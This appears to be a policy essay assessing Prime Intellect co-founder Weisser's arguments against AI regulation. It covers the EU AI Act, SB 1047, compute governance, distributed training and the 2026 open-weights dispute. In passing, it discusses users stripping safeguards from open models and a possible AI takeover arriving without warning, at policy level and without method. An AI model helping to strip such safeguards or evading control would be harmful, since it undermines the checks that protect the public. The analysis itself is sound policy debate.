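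Kimi K3, the first major test, fell well short. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that British and American government testers found it far behind the leading US models at offensive hacking, though better than GLM-5.2. This is some evidence that the gap in hacking is growing again, but weak evidence about AI in general. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* puts the general lag at four to eight months and says it has narrowed over two years. Both could be true, since a six-month lag covers a larger difference in ability when the best models are improving faster. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* (2026) also puts open models only months behind in capability, but far behind on safety.

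On the panel AI Engineer recorded in mid-2026, Weisser said open models would stay very close to the frontier and might catch up further if closed models slowed down. That would benefit his customers but give defenders less time to prepare. If open models overtake Fable within a year, as he also predicted, their users could remove restrictions like the ones Anthropic puts on Fable's answers about biology.

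The blogger Scott Alexander is calmer about the near future, for reasons quite different from Weisser's. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* (2026), he agrees that open weights could decide whether people enter the age of AI as "free yeomen" or "corporate serfs". He thinks nobody knows how to align AI yet, but argues that if the big labs worked it out, their closed models would be about six months ahead of any dangerous open one and could use that time to warn people and prepare.

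He is more troubled by misuse, but expects governments to react in time. He thinks attacks with AI will probably get worse gradually, and that the first serious hack or AI-assisted anthrax mailing will cause such a panic that governments ban open weights. He argues that campaigning for a ban now would use up political goodwill that safety advocates need for the risk of an AI takeover, which might come without warning. He admits that because bioterrorism is rare and AI is progressing fast, AI could go from slightly useful to extremely useful to terrorists before any of them tried it.

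Labenz's objection also applies to Alexander's argument. A ban after the first attack could stop developers from publishing stronger models and companies from hosting existing ones, but people who had already downloaded the model used in the attack would still have their copies and could improve them in private. Waiting is therefore safe only if the models already in circulation by then, even with further training, cannot cause a much larger disaster than the one that prompted the ban.

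## Which regulation he opposes and which he would accept

Weisser set out most of his views on regulation in his early 2025 interview on The Cognitive Revolution. He attacked the European Union's AI Act, a Californian bill and the idea of regulating computing power. But he also asked for stricter rules on closed models, so he does not reject all regulation.

### His objections

Weisser told Labenz that well-intentioned companies follow the rules, but "the bad actors, they don't care." *Beyond the Binary* gives an example that supports him. Meta's licence prohibited military use of its open models, and people allegedly used them for Chinese military purposes anyway. But a licence restricts people who already have the model, while the laws Weisser named apply mainly to the companies that build or sell AI. Somebody planning a cyberattack will usually download a model that a law-abiding company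 has published rather than train a frontier model themselves, so rules that only law-abiding companies follow still affect what criminals can get.

The objection is stronger if developers in other countries can ignore the rules. Weisser argued that regulation pushes computing and talent abroad, as happened when China banned Bitcoin mining. Much of the mining moved to the United States, and some went to places with cheap energy, such as Iceland. He said data centres were now booming in Malaysia and Singapore for similar reasons, and that he and Hagemann had left Europe partly because of its regulation. Regulation may well have been one reason, but America also had more computing power and more investors.

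A Bitcoin miner can sell to the whole world from anywhere, while an AI company usually wants customers in particular countries. The EU's law covers any company that puts a model on the European market, wherever it trained the model, so moving a data centre to Malaysia would not avoid it. But open weights make the law harder to enforce, because Europeans can download a model from a developer with no business in Europe.

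In *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, Cheung and Wang (2026) report that the Chinese government is moving towards allowing free release of basic models, requiring security reviews for frontier models and restricting the most sensitive ones to domestic use. If it does, American rules would push less work to China than Weisser feared. The Chinese restrictions could also hurt his own company, which built INTELLECT-3 from a Chinese model.

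Weisser also said that big labs and technology companies had co-opted many AI safety campaigners. He did not name anyone, but the labs' lobbying gives some grounds for suspicion. According to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026), both companies were warning policymakers about powerful open models, and both stood to benefit from closer government scrutiny of them. Yet only days later, OpenAI signed a letter defending open weights. Techdirt (2026) reports that Nvidia organized the letter, and Nvidia sells chips to the people who train and run open models. Both sides have money at stake, so it is more useful to ask whom a particular rule would burden.

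His last objection is that people who helped to bring about AI regulation now regret it. He said he knew some of the biggest funders of policy work, and key policy staff at the leading labs, who felt this way. The claim is unverified, because he named nobody and gave no checkable details. When Labenz asked which policies they regretted, Weisser named the EU AI Act and "the California act". But by his own account, supporters of the Californian law said they should have worked for a national one instead, which means they still want regulation. The lab employees who signed the July 2026 letter on pacing automated AI development evidently want it too.

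### The two laws he named

The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024. The Act bans a few uses of AI, such as social scoring, and regulates high-risk uses such as hiring. It also has separate rules for general-purpose models. Their developers must:

- keep technical documentation and give the necessary parts to companies that build on the model;
- have a policy for complying with copyright law;
- publish a summary of the training data.

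If a model poses "systemic risk", its developer must also test it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. The Act presumes such a risk when training took more than 10^25 operations.

Developers who publish a model's weights under a free licence don't have to supply the documentation, but they still need the copyright policy and the summary. They lose this exemption if the model poses systemic risk. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 explains how to comply. According to *Beyond the Binary*, the code takes into account that developers can hardly monitor an open model after release, and it recommends safeguards and clear documentation beforehand.

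Weisser said the Act had had no impact except to make things worse for small AI startups, but he spoke too early to know. The first bans took effect on 2 February 2025, probably a few days after the interview was recorded, and the duties for general-purpose models began six months later, on 2 August. Startups may already have been paying lawyers or avoiding Europe, so some of the harm could have come before the rules applied, but the benefits could not have.

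He also said that Europe's AI community was dead, though he added it had hardly been alive before. Mistral, the leading French developer, is a counterexample. It publishes open-weight models and has reportedly committed to the code of practice.

The European Commission could not fine developers of general-purpose models until 2 August 2026. An amendment that took effect a week earlier postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The AI Act is therefore only partly in operation, and it is too early to say whether it makes anyone safer.

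"The California act" was apparently SB 1047, since Labenz named that bill a few minutes later. It would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write and publish a safety plan, hire outside auditors, and be able to shut the model down. They would also have had to take reasonable care to prevent disasters such as mass deaths or $500 million in damage from a cyberattack.

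The duty to shut a model down covered only copies under the developer's control, so publishing weights would have remained legal. But the duty of care extended to versions modified by other people, unless they had spent more than $10 million on the modifications. An open developer would have had to consider what strangers might do to its model, which is the problem Labenz later raised with Weisser. Labenz had gone back and forth on the bill before deciding it was "pretty reasonable". He summed it up as a published safety plan and some outside scrutiny, but didn't mention that it covered modified versions, the part that mattered most for open weights.

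Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, four months before the interview. He objected that it singled out the largest models although smaller ones might be just as dangerous. A year later he signed a narrower law, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety policies and report serious incidents. Weisser never said which part of SB 1047 he opposed. The bill never became law, so it is not an example of regulation that failed in practice.

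Neither law's testing rules would have applied to Prime Intellect's first model, INTELLECT-1. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) puts the model's training at about 6 × 10^22 operations. The EU's threshold for systemic risk is roughly 170 times that figure, and California's threshold is roughly 1,700 times that figure.

Weisser was more hopeful about America, though he thought it had been about to repeat Europe's mistake under President Biden. President Trump had revoked Biden's main order on AI safety that month. But by June 2026 Trump's government had its own order on reviewing AI models, and Lambert and Xu mention a proposal in Congress for more legislation.

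### Distributed training and compute governance

Compute governance means regulating AI by monitoring or limiting the chips and data centres that developers use. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) explains that this approach is appealing because large data centres are easy to detect and only a few companies own them. Weisser called the idea "extremely naive" and "extremely dangerous". He said it made no sense once people could train models on scattered computers, and added that Jack Clark had also told its supporters to update their views.

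The argument depends on how often the computers have to exchange results. Epoch AI calculates that training a 671-billion-parameter model would take 5,000 years if they did so after every step over ordinary home connections. DiLoCo cuts that traffic by a factor of up to 500, and developers can shrink the updates further by rounding the numbers. *I can do it with a distributed heart* reports that INTELLECT-1 used 30 clusters of eight chips each, with at most 14 online at once. An inspector looking for a large building full of chips would not find one, and if such a network grew large enough, the government would have to trace thousands of small machines in many countries.

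Nobody had come close to training a frontier model this way by the end of 2025. Epoch AI found that the largest such projects had used about a thousandth of the computing power used to train models such as xAI's Grok 4. The biggest active network it found, Covenant AI's Templar, had about a three-hundredth of the capacity of a frontier data centre.

Weisser saw no reason the method would not scale, and Epoch AI agrees that it is probably feasible at frontier size. But going from one site to eight wastes about a third of the computing, and Epoch AI roughly extrapolates that a network of 10,000 sites would need six times as much computing as a single data centre.

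The harder problem is finding enough chips. Distributed projects have grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier training, so they would catch up around 2031 if both trends continued. Epoch AI doubts this will happen this decade. It estimates that today's networks could grow 30-fold to 3,000-fold. The low figure comes from Folding@home, in which volunteers lent their computers to medical research, and the high one from the money people have invested in Bitcoin mining.

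Few companies know more about distributed training than Prime Intellect, so its return to a single cluster for INTELLECT-3 also counts against Weisser's claim. One site may have been faster or cheaper, but a regulator watching large clusters could have noticed the run.

Hagemann made a different argument in the interview. Even the biggest companies will spread their training over several sites, he said, because they cannot get enough electricity in one place. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* gives the same reason, that five gigawatts are hard to find at a single location. But a few enormous sites owned by one company and joined by special cables are still easy to track, which makes them a much smaller problem for governments than thousands of machines on the ordinary internet.

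Weisser was therefore wrong to say that compute governance makes no sense, at least for frontier models and for now. His case is stronger for smaller models. Epoch AI concludes that, because of distributed projects, governments can regulate models by watching data centres only above a certain scale. If developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing, dangerous models may eventually fall below that scale.

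Reinforcement learning makes this more likely, since most of the work can run on scattered machines. More than 800 nodes contributed to INTELLECT-2, which started from an existing open model. A government that monitored only a model's original training would miss later improvements like this.

### What he would accept

Weisser approves of the labs' own red-teaming, wants more money for alignment research and thinks governments should focus on people who misuse AI. None of these positions would require new duties for developers. He contrasted alignment research with funding for policy, which he said "quite quickly goes wrong."

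Voluntary testing has left large gaps, though. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) reviewed 37 families of open models released between January 2025 and April 2026. Only one met all the standards they propose for testing such models, and most met none, though developers who missed these standards may still have done some testing. A more basic problem is that when each developer decides for itself what is safe, the least cautious one determines what everybody can download. *Beyond the Binary* gives an example from 2025, when Anthropic warned that its closed model Opus 4 might help people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Around the same time, DeepSeek published an open model with few restrictions that scored higher than Opus 4 on general tests.

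He proposed tougher regulation only for closed models. He told Labenz they should face "more stringent regulation" than open ones because outsiders cannot see inside them. He wanted the labs to let outsiders examine their code and test their models more deeply than a programming interface allows. He did not say who should choose these outsiders or what should happen if they found something dangerous.

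This is a reasonable case for inspecting closed models, but it does not show that open models need less regulation. Nobody can recall an open model, so the most important checks have to come before release.

The EU Act already contains part of what Weisser wants, although he called it one of the worst ideas in history. The Act exempts open developers from some paperwork, partly because anyone can examine what they publish. But the exemption ends when a model becomes powerful enough to pose systemic risk. He would presumably object to that, since he said the world would be safer if all frontier models were open.

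### The dispute of 2026

By 2026 the debate had shifted to what should happen before a developer releases a powerful open model. Weisser had already signed the ATOM Project's August 2025 appeal, *Towards fully open models for US research & industry*. It warns that American researchers increasingly depend on Chinese open models and calls for several American labs with at least 10,000 leading chips each. It asks for investment and says little about safety rules.

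The appeal also fits badly with Weisser's hopes for small, scattered data centres. According to the appeal, dividing the money among many smaller projects would not produce leading models, because none of them would have enough computing power in one place. Distributed training is supposed to solve that problem. Weisser may have signed because he agreed with the main goal, even though the appeal is based on the assumption that leading open models will come from large clusters.

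Prime Intellect also signed, as a company, the letter on open weights that Microsoft published on 24 July 2026. More than 270 organisations had joined by 3 August. The signatories admit that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", but they ask policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" and to give startups and researchers more access to computing power. They also want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". Weisser did not sign in his own name, and nothing in the text suggests that he helped write it. The letter is milder than what he said in 2025, since it does not call for stricter regulation of closed models.

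Anthropic did not sign. On 27 July its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had never called for a ban on open weights. He described open models without dangerous abilities as a public good, and said that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would not stop criminals. On that point he and Weisser agree. Amodei proposed three other measures:

- tighter limits on selling advanced chips to China;
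- a crackdown on large-scale distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's answers;
- compulsory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, before release.

The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons and alignment. Less capable models, such as those from startups and universities, would be exempt. Anthropic had already set out similar duties in June in its *Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026). These included outside evaluators and disclosure of the results, which would give Weisser some of the inspection he wanted. But Amodei also wants the government to be able to block a model that fails the tests (Fiegerman, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Says Government Should Be Able to Block New Models*).

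The programmer Xe Iaso (2026) argues in *Anthropic posted cringe on main* that the whole package amounts to a ban, and that people who support it are therefore supporting a ban. Techdirt similarly accuses Amodei of wanting to forbid the conditions that make good open models possible. It says compulsory tests could become so expensive that only the largest companies could afford them. It also says the crackdown on distillation would do nothing for safety, since a test detects dangerous abilities however a model acquired them.

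Techdirt overlooks Amodei's main reason for opposing distillation, that it helps the Chinese government catch up. Testing would not prevent that. The complaint about costs is more serious. Even if Prime Intellect were small enough to be exempt, it would still need larger developers to publish models it could build on, and those developers would have to pass the tests.

Whether a test amounts to a ban depends on what a model has to do to pass. Suppose an open model and a closed one could each help somebody make a biological weapon, but usually refuse. If testers only count refusals, both might pass, though users could soon strip the safeguards from the open one. If testers also try to remove the safeguards, the open model fails, while the closed one may pass because its owner can restrict access to the weights. The stricter test would in effect ban open release of the most dangerous models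 until somebody found safeguards that users could not remove. It would not affect models without such abilities.

Amodei says tests should settle how risky open models are, but his colleague Guillaume Princen, who runs Anthropic's international business, seems to have decided already. Princen told Bloomberg that open models carry more risk by definition, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's international chief says open models carry more risk by definition*. Constantin notes that Amodei's own position is narrower. Still, Princen's remark gives developers of open models some reason to want independent testers and a published pass mark.

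The letter's demand for demonstrated harms has the opposite weakness. If "demonstrated" includes a test in which a model helps to design a weapon, the letter's signatories and Amodei hold similar positions. If it means that somebody must be hurt first, the developer will learn that the model is dangerous only when it is too late to withdraw it.

In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel of the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels research institute, propose that developers keep publishing most models but release riskier ones in stages. AI safety institutes would help set the thresholds. If a scientifically valuable model exceeded them, approved researchers could download it under security rules, much as they now get access to medical records in the UK Biobank. Other people could experiment with it on a protected server without getting the weights.

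This would allow much of the outside research that Weisser wants. But the three authors accept that some models may never be safe enough to publish, and that most of the world might then have no access to them. Weisser would probably see that as the concentration of power he fears most, even if a safety institute had approved it.
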